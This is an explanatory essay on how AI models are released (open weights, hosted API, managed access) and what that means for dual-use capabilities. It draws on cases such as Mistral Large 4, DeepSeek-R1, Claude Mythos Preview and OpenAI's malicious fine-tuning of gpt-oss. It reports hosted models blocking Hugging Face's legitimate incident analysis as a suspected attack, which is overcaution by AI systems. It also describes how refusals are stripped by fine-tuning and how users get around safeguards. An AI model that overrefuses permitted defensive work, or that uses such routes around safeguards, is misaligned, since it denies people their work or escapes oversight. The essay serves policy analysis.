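# Open Weights, API Access and the Public Availability of Dual-Use AI Capabilities

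## What gets released, and what "public" can mean

Companies that build large AI models make them public in different ways. A company can post the model itself online for anyone to copy, or keep it on its own servers and let customers use it remotely. It can also publish a paper on how it built the model, or only announce that the model exists and how well it scores on tests. People call nearly all of these "releases", although each gives outsiders something different.

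The differences matter most for dual-use capabilities, which are model abilities that can help with both legitimate work and serious harm. Finding software flaws is a common example, since a bank's security team can repair the same flaw that a criminal would use to break in. Another is troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Whether the public can use such a capability depends heavily on how the developer releases it.

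### One model, four kinds of release

Mistral, a French AI company, announced Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promoted it mainly for cybersecurity. The model is a useful example because it went through several kinds of release over the following weeks.

Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that the company had used about 4,000 chips, a half to a third as many as most Chinese laboratories. The company also described a system that generates hundreds of thousands of practice environments for the model, some of them for hunting software vulnerabilities. If Mistral had only announced the model, outsiders could have read its test scores and rival laboratories would have learned that a cluster of this size is enough to build it, but nobody outside the company could have queried it.

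A paper would have revealed more. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral promised to describe the model's architecture, its safety tests and the later phases of its training. If Mistral had published only those details, a skilled reader could have tried to build something similar, but would still have had to collect the data, write the code and pay for the computing. Clubic puts Mistral's own training at two months on those 4,000 chips, or nearly six million chip-hours if they all ran throughout.

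On 6 October Mistral also opened a preview through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. Clubic gives the price as $0.68 per million tokens sent and $2.09 per million generated. A token is a word or part of one. Outsiders needed no special hardware or knowledge of how Mistral had trained the model. Mistral said it would monitor use and automatically block malicious requests, especially those about cyberattacks. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reported that the company also planned a private API that would give leading security firms and state authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions.

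On 29 October, two days later than planned, Mistral posted the model for download on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. Anyone could then copy, run and retrain it, though running it takes more than a home computer. Every example in Mistral's documentation uses eight graphics processors, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* points out.

Mistral posted the model's weights that day. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and Large 4 has about a trillion of them. Together with the architecture (the structure that the numbers fit into), they make up the working model. An open-weight release publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. With hosted access, or API access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and users only send requests and receive outputs. Managed access is hosted access for vetted users, often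 with fewer restrictions on sensitive work. Mistral's private API is an example.

Those restrictions are part of a model's safeguards: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Safeguards can make a large difference to what a user gets. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave the Large 4 preview 82% on an end-to-end cybersecurity test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 0% on the same test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 1%. Refusals, rather than lack of skill, probably account for most of the gap, since both American models declined some of the tasks, and Astra scored 37% on another of the firm's cybersecurity tests, where Large 4 scored only 16%. Such a score measures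 what a hosted service will do for the tester, which may be much less than the underlying model can do.

### The range of options

Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, set out the best-known scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels, from most closed to most open, are a model kept entirely by its developer, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or an API, a downloadable model, and a model with all its components public. The third and fourth levels leave the model on the provider's machines, so the term hosted access can cover both. In her account, more closed release helps keep risks in check but concentrates power in a few companies.

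Even six levels are a simplification. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and points out that "downloadable" covers many combinations. A developer may publish weights and architecture but hold back the rest, and the benefits and risks depend on which components are released. Developers can also restrict who downloads. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed open-weight models in 2024 and gave the example of weights released to vetted researchers but not to the general public. It added that a model can be open at one stage of its life and closed at another, as when a company builds a closed product on an open base model. Large 4 is now open and closed at the same time. Its general version is free to download, while selected partners such as the security firm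 Orange Cyberdefense use a specialised variant, according to news.at.

"Open weight" is a narrower term than "open source". In software, open source means that people can inspect, change and redistribute the code. For an AI model, the equivalent would include the training data and training code, and most "open" releases leave out at least one of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users cannot reproduce such a model from scratch. The OECD has argued that "open source", a term from software, does not fully capture the complexities of AI.

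Companies use the term "open source" loosely. In December 2025, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3, then its flagship, under a standard permissive licence and described this as "open-sourcing" its models. Yet NVIDIA's entry for the model, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025), lists the training data's type, collection, labelling and properties as "Undisclosed". The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fuller release of a much smaller model, with 16 billion parameters, that included the weights, training code, training configurations and data mixtures. Another laboratory could use that material to study how the model was made and try to reproduce it.

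The missing training data matters less for misuse than one might expect. Someone who wants to use a capability, or remove the refusals that block it, needs the weights but has little need for the original data. Özcan and colleagues single out weights because they are the component that lets other people repurpose a model.

Licences differ too. The one for Large 4 permits commercial use and further training, but anyone who wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Such terms do little to stop people who aren't worried about being sued. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use although the licence prohibited it.

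### How these options came about, 2018–2025

The models in the history below are far weaker than current ones, but the release options that companies use today date back to that period.

In 2018 a group of researchers studying malicious uses of AI raised "central access" as a possible security measure. Firms were already selling services such as image recognition without showing customers the technical details. The researchers asked whether the same commercial arrangement could let many people use a capability while reducing the scope for misuse. They posed this as a research question and acknowledged that, as computing power and expertise spread, more people would be able to do without the central provider.

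OpenAI tried a different measure in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated text. It announced the model in February and, citing the risk of misuse, published only a small version. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. This is the standard early example of a staged release, which is meant to leave time for safety research and let the risks at one stage become apparent before the developer widens access. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI took about nine months to release GPT-2 in full, while Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a vastly more capable model, 23 days after its preview. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports, however, that governments and companies tested the model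 in between, and that Mistral credited this testing with improving the model's performance.

In 2022, Toby Shevlane, at the University of Oxford, broadened the 2018 idea and called it structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), he proposed that developers provide capabilities through controlled interfaces so that they can enforce rules on use, monitor activity and revoke access. Seger and colleagues took a similar position in 2023, advising against unrestricted release of the most capable models. They suggested staged release and gated access instead, which they thought would preserve many of the aims of open source.

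Many developers did release their weights. In December 2023 Mistral published the weights of Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another and no single party has control. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, and the largest of the ten had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

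### Five questions to ask of a release

The terms "open" and "public" are too imprecise to establish what a stranger can do with a dual-use capability, and export law adds its own meaning of "published". Splitting the matter into five questions is more useful.

1. Who can obtain it? The answer may be everyone, every paying customer, a list of vetted partners, or nobody outside the company. Formal availability can also overstate the matter. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told NTIA that the default state of content posted on the internet is obscurity, and that wide availability depends on platforms and on people sharing it.

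2. Can it be withdrawn? A hosted model can disappear on a date of the provider's choosing. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) shows this happening in the ordinary course of business: the company, which also serves other developers' models, set 31 October 2026 as the day on which it would retire GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and directed customers to its successor. With weights there is no such date. A website can take them down, but people who already have copies can pass them on. Size makes some difference here, because large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand has someone to reach. Mistral counts the lack of a recall as an advantage. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Journal du Net that open weights guarantee that nobody can cut users off, and Lample said that some customers had been unable to defend themselves with closed models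 because they had little or no access to them.

3. Can the provider see and refuse a use? A hosted provider can detect misuse, close accounts and improve its safeguards as people find ways around them. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, says that an open-weight release gives up these options permanently. Some protection does go out with the weights. Mistral says that the published Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, a figure from its own tests, but users can remove refusals by further training, and nobody at Mistral will see them do it. Hosting is no guarantee either, since users also find wordings that get past the safeguards of closed models.

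4. How much work remains before it is usable? Somebody with only a paper has to build the model. Somebody with weights has to find the hardware and set it up, and somebody with an API account has to type a request.

5. What would the person have had anyway? If an equally good model is already available for download, one more may change little, and if nothing comparable exists it may change a lot. The usual name for the difference is marginal risk.

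The same model can be public by some of these questions and not by others. On 7 October a customer with an ordinary laptop could use Large 4 at once and process a great deal of text for a few dollars. That made the model quite public by the first and fourth questions, but not by the second and third, because Mistral could read requests, block them and end the preview. On 30 October the weights were available to download, and nobody could recall them or supervise their use. But the same customer could not run them on his laptop, and any other company needed Mistral's agreement to host the model for him. Downloading the weights would have gained him very little. The people who gained were those whose requests Mistral would have blocked and who could buy or rent eight graphics processors.

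## How releasing an idea differs from releasing a working model

Mistral promised a paper on Large 4 and later posted the model's weights. The weights are an artefact that works as delivered. A paper conveys ideas: methods, results and the fact that something is possible. Somebody must still turn these into a working model.

The risk of releasing an idea depends on who can use it. An unskilled person who wants to do harm within a month would generally need a working model and gain little from the ideas behind it. A well-funded laboratory, however, may learn more from one good paper than from a rival's finished model.

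### Kinds of hazardous information

The usual vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which predates the models. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form in which the information spreads, and four of his forms apply to AI releases.

In "Information Hazards", Nick Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. His example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed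 at it.

An attention hazard arises when somebody points to information that was already public. A hostile person has many possible ways of doing harm to search through, and experts who publicly discuss their worries about one method shorten that search. A template hazard comes from an example that people imitate. Bostrom was thinking mainly of bad role models, but he also mentions company processes and organisational structures that a competitor can copy.

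AI releases fit these categories fairly well. Weights are data, but they are closer to use than a blueprint, because someone must still build the weapon a blueprint describes, while weights run as soon as suitable hardware loads them. Training code is also data, but a reader can train only the models that his computing budget allows. A research paper mostly conveys ideas, plus some data if it lists exact settings. An announcement with test scores creates both an idea hazard and an attention hazard, because rivals learn that a capability exists and everyone else learns where to look. The template category covers, for example, a laboratory's published procedure for searching code for flaws.

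Secrecy can also be a hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release runs a similar risk. Bostrom doesn't estimate how large any of these hazards is or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

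### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a way to do part of that weighing two years before Shevlane proposed structured access. They ask whether publishing a piece of research will, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They leave out other effects of publication, such as faster science and more outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a field might reasonably publish research that fails their test.

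Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. Researchers often add that a rival group would soon have published the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count. They want each researcher to ask which decision he or she would like the whole field to adopt. The marginal-risk approach, by contrast, counts what other developers have already released. Releasing the tenth model of its kind may add almost no risk and still follow a policy that would be bad for the whole field to adopt.

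Attackers can use published knowledge only if they come across it, understand it and can apply it, and only if it is sufficient for their purpose. Some publications contain everything a person needs to do harm, while others are useless without a large investment and further know-how. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, as when the design of a detection system shows people how to evade it.

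Publishing an idea most helps attackers of middling ability, in what the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". The most capable can apply almost any idea but would often have found it themselves, and the least capable, who would never have found it, cannot use it. Let *d* be the chance that an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and *a* the chance that he can use it once he has it. Publication raises his chance of success from *a* × *d* to *a*, a gain of *a* × (1 − *d*). In an invented example, a novice with *a* = 0.02 and *d* = 0 gains 2 percentage points, a state laboratory with *a* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.9 gains about 10, and a competent small group with *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1 gains 63.

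Who gains from a publication depends on the type of knowledge it contains. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had helps even very strong groups. A ready-made attack program also benefits people with hardly any skill.

The same two questions apply to defenders, along with how many more people will start working on a solution after publication. A warning achieves little if defenders already knew about the problem.

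Last, a fix has to exist, and people have to be able to distribute it. A small change can remove some weaknesses, while others are part of a system's basic design. A website's operator can fix it for all users at once, but other fixes require millions of people to change their hardware or habits.

Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can choose how much to publish, and list the possible outputs roughly in order of usability: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks (weights) and easy-to-use tools. Different readers gain from each. A strong insight matters most to very capable groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code matters more to weaker groups, since the strongest could write their own from the paper. Weights matter to people who can't afford to train a model. Publishing outputs further down the list therefore raises *a*, in the arithmetic above,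 for weak actors and changes little for strong ones.

However, publishing an idea often leads other people to write the code and tools soon afterward, so the two authors recommend judging a whole line of research instead of a single paper. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, some critics said its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but other groups had begun to solve that problem before the end of the year.

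### The analogy with software vulnerabilities

People on both sides of the GPT-2 argument borrowed from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately, waits for a patch and then publishes. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for this practice. Its critics used the same tradition to argue for more openness. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to produce fake news, and published the code and eventually the weights. The team reasoned that malicious people could build their own model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws.

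Shevlane and Dafoe think that these arguments apply poorly to AI because they depend on features of software. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and most users receive it through automatic updates. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a given flaw themselves, so keeping it secret provides little protection.

In other fields, publishing an idea does less to help defenders. In 2003 a security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. There was no cheap remedy, since every affected building would have had to change its locks. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because publishing a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

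The two authors consider much AI misuse similar to the case of the locks. Their main example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and cannot be patched. Detection is of limited help because attackers can train a model against the detector. When the Grover team discarded the articles that its own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might require mass surveillance and would flag many real people. Defenders such as Facebook also employed many AI researchers and could probably have made the relevant discoveries themselves. The authors tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

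That conclusion is based on the misuse that people feared in 2019. When a model finds software vulnerabilities, the weakness does lie in software that programmers can patch, so part of the objection no longer applies. But releasing such a model differs from disclosing a vulnerability, because a patch can fix the disclosed flaw but can't stop the model from finding new ones.

Such models also strain the old disclosure practice. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. Given only the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to the code change that fixed it, the model produced working attacks on systems not yet patched. Each such attack used to take skilled researchers days or weeks.

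Defenders of openness have a serious reply, drawn from a much older argument about secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace that argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly, saying to assume that the enemy knows the system. "Security by obscurity" is the opposite practice of relying on keeping a system's workings secret.

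Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it somewhat harder to attack. But they object that people who rely on secrecy become complacent and cut themselves off from outsiders who would have found the mistakes. Attackers can also find flaws that nobody has published. Hall and colleagues don't favour publishing everything at once, and they note that the security field generally prefers disclosure in stages. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found.

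This is a good argument for publishing safety tests, safeguard designs and the weaknesses of AI systems, but a weaker one for publishing weights. Kerckhoffs was writing about something that defends its owner, and his principle allows for a secret key, which the owner can change if it leaks. A developer cannot change a model's weights in the copies that other people hold. An attacker who downloads a vulnerability-finding model also uses it to study other people's defences rather than the model's own. The argument does show that withholding a model is not a lasting defence, because a bank that is safe only while one company keeps a model to itself is relying on obscurity.

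### Ideas and artefacts compared

The main differences are as follows.

| | Idea | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Enough to build the thing | Enough to run it |
| Cost of reproduction | Research, data and computing | A copy, plus hardware to run it |
| Speed of spread | Experts learn it in days, but may need months to use it | Usable on the first day |
| Recall | Impossible once people understand it | Impossible for downloaded copies, possible for a hosted service |
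| Use in building something better | High for capable groups, including on larger models | Saves work at once, but starts from one model's level |

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Someone without that training could not have got that far by reading about the model.

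Releasing an idea and releasing model weights differ less in how easily they can be undone than people often assume. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but they fall further behind every month as newer models come out. A good idea fits into a paragraph and still works on next year's model. A laboratory with more chips than the inventor may also get more out of it.

Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to keep military secrets that are more than about one generation ahead of its rivals. If so, a leading country that speeds up its research will not extend its lead, and will only cause every country to get more destructive weapons sooner. AI laboratories that publish their methods, or whose results clearly suggest them, may be in the same position.

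### Toxic molecules, 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a generative model to propose new drugs, with a scoring system that penalized predicted toxicity. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about misuse, the company's researchers tried rewarding toxicity instead. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that within six hours the system had generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. The software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the result doesn't show how easily anyone could produce a weapon.

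The researchers published the finding, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms and takes one sentence to explain. They withheld the data hazard, which was the list of new molecules and the altered system.

"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" gave novices almost no practical help. They would still have needed the software, a good toxicity model and enough chemistry to judge the results, and making the substance would have been much harder. A state with a chemical weapons programme already knew plenty of lethal compounds. The paper most affected competent computational chemists who had never thought of using such software to find toxic molecules. The company withheld its system, but this was no great obstacle to them because similar open-source programs were already available. The paper acknowledged that the molecules could be erased but the knowledge of how to recreate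 them could not.

The case for publishing is that defenders seem not to have been aware of the problem. The authors had worked in the field for years and admitted that the possibility had never occurred to them. A warning therefore had some value, even though no patch existed. The company also said that it would restrict any models it offered to the public in future or put them behind an API. Those measures could still protect the models after the idea had been published.

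### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

The toxic molecules case involved a simple idea. OpenAI's o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, is a harder case. The model worked through a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and it did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI offered it only as a hosted service. The company showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, partly to keep its competitive advantage.

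OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) said that the company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also showed that the model's scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. It did not describe the rewards, the data or the size of the model. Rival laboratories therefore had proof that the approach worked and a general direction to follow, but no detailed instructions for reproducing it.

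DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after the debut of OpenAI's o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the debut, it published DeepSeek-R1 with a paper and the full weights, under a licence that allows almost any use.

The paper supplied the recipe. DeepSeek took an existing base model, gave it problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and had it write several answers to each. It then compared each answer with the others in its group:

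advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Reinforcement learning alone raised a first version's score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek added some example solutions and further rounds of training to produce the final model, which scored about as well as o1 on the same test. The paper also described two popular approaches that had not worked for DeepSeek. This information doesn't help somebody who only wants to use a model, but it can save another laboratory months of work.

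Within four days of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which used the recipe in the R1 paper to train a small open model on a number puzzle for less than $30. They did not need R1's weights. Their work showed that the method worked, but the resulting model was good at only that one puzzle.

People who wanted the full capability used the weights. Companies could host R1 themselves straight away. DeepSeek had also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. In February another Berkeley group trained the smallest of these further with reinforcement learning, for about $4,500. The result was DeepScaleR, which its developers reported scored slightly higher than o1's preview version on the mathematics competition.

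| What others had | What somebody did with it | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that o1 worked, and the general direction | DeepSeek built R1 | 130 days | $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model |
| R1's method | TinyZero reproduced it on a number puzzle | 4 days | Under $30 |
| Weights of a small model distilled from R1 | DeepScaleR improved it for mathematics | About 3 weeks | About $4,500 |

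The figures in the table can't be compared directly, because they describe very different achievements and leave out salaries and failed experiments. The first row probably also overstates how much the announcement helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison method in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Still, hiding o1's reasoning and weights kept the capability exclusive for less than five months. After R1's release, a small university group could study and extend that capability, which almost no one could do the previous autumn.

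### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Reasoning and coding skills also turned out to matter for cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received access so that they could fix flaws first, as did more than 40 other organisations. The public received only the announcement and a long technical post.

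Those documents revealed that a model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn many of them into working attacks, or exploits. In one test, Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched. Anthropic's previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

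Anthropic also said that it had not explicitly trained the model for this skill, which it attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A competitor could conclude that it needed no secret dataset and would probably develop the same skill by improving its models in the usual way.

The search procedure was simple as well. The researchers put a program in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy checked the reports. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw.

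Anthropic withheld the model and the details of more than 99% of the flaws, because the software's maintainers had not patched them yet. For some of these flaws it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that the two match. This lets Anthropic prove later that a finding existed without telling attackers what it was. Outsiders cannot judge the finding in the meantime, however, and *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, complained that the public had seen only selected successes. Readers could not tell, for instance, how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable.

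Others could test the few flaws that Anthropic described in full. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant pieces of code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic had featured most prominently, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model reconstructed the whole problem, another reconstructed most of it, and a third declared the code robust.

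Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. He acknowledges that he isolated the faulty function for the models, sometimes added hints, and did not ask them to build a working attack. The models also raised many false alarms. Fort tested six of them three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one recognised every time that the code was safe, and four were wrong in most or all runs.

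Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used two larger models that were publicly available through an API, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Vidoc, another vendor, directed them to the affected files and let them decide how to divide the work, for less than $30 per file. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in three out of three runs. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither model got more than a partial result on the other two cases, and Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full FreeBSD attack.

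Commentators drew stronger conclusions from this than the tests could support. The Decoder headlined its report *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although the report itself said that the replications did not dispute the model's overall performance. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes how widely sceptics cited Fort's result and how much help his models had received. Anthropic had already searched enormous codebases and published where the flaws were, and after that a model costing a few cents could detect one of them. Much of the value had been in knowing where to look, which the announcement disclosed. This was safe in these cases because patches existed.

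Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview a step change in the ability to build attacks and give this as a main reason for its restricted release. They work for Anthropic, but outside evidence supports their assessment. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

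Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its conclusion about finding flaws was less certain. Severe vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly.

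The announcement did not give anyone access to Mythos Preview's most worrying skill. But it showed capable groups that the skill was attainable and roughly how to pursue it, and it drew attention to a type of search that cheaper models could already do in part. It is hard to say how much any particular group learned. AISLE had been using other companies' models to find flaws since mid-2025, so it hardly needed Anthropic to explain the method.

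AISLE soon made the method easier for others to use by releasing nano-analyzer as open source. The program, presented in AISLE's *System Over Model*, uses small models to scan an entire codebase and does not need anyone to point out the right function. In repeated tests it detected the FreeBSD flaw, which AISLE already knew about. More tellingly, it also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Someone who read Anthropic's post in April had to build their own search procedure, but can now download one along with an open-weight model to run it.

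## What downloadable weights make available

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and has suitable hardware can run it privately, change it, connect it to other programs and share copies without an account or anyone's permission.

Anyone who downloads a model also avoids most of the work that went into making it. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s, which are high-end AI chips. It runs on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 GB, as much as many laptops have.

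### What people do with the files

Running a model privately helps defenders as well as criminals, because a provider's safeguards can't interrupt their work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, including Claude Opus, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis as a suspected attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

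People can also change a model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on selected material. A company might do this to adapt a model to its products. Others alter models to stop them from refusing requests. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that when the Financial Times tried this on Meta's Llama 3.3, removing the safeguards took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

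Only one person has to do this for each model, because everyone else can download the result without knowing how to alter models. The developer of one removal program told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person can download a file many times. But Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions without refusals, so they are easy to find.

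Tools can greatly extend what a model can do. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to search the web and run programs, and users can connect them to other software. In biology, this might be a specialised program that predicts how a protein behaves and normally takes training to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents could manage the first steps of using such programs, which could lower the expertise that a user needs. A hosted provider can decide which tools to offer, but a developer can't control which tools people connect to a model they have downloaded.

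### What the developer gives up

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) calls an open-weight release irreversible because the developer can no longer update filters, monitor the model's use, close accounts or shut the model down.

The loss of monitoring may be the least visible of these changes. Anthropic discovered that some customers had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had used a downloaded model, its developer would not have known and would have had no accounts to ban.

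Outsiders can observe a small part of how people use downloaded models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying internet-accessible computers that ran open models. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report, says that they found thousands of such installations, hundreds of them with the safeguards deliberately removed. They could read the operator's standing instructions in about a quarter of the models, and 7.5% of those instructions could have enabled harmful activity. The survey covered only machines that their owners had left exposed, so it would have missed criminals who kept theirs hidden.

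A developer also loses control over how capable the model becomes. It tests the model before release with current tools and training methods, but other people may later find better ones. DeepScaleR, the Berkeley group's improvement on a small DeepSeek model, is a harmless example. AISLE's nano-analyzer is another, and it required no change to any model's weights. When somebody discovers a way to get more out of a hosted model, the provider can test the model again and tighten its safeguards. With an open-weight model, anyone who has a copy can apply the discovery. A pre-release test should therefore estimate what other people will later be able to get the model to do.

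### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI attempted such an estimate before it released gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. In a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning, they trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it and then measured the result.

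The imagined attacker had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. It left out the third risk OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because it thought the model was far from dangerous in that area. The team mainly wanted to know whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise.

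For biology, the team made a version that refused almost nothing and trained it to use web searches and specialist material. The team then ran four main tests.

| Test | What the model had to do | Expert score | Result after fine-tuning |
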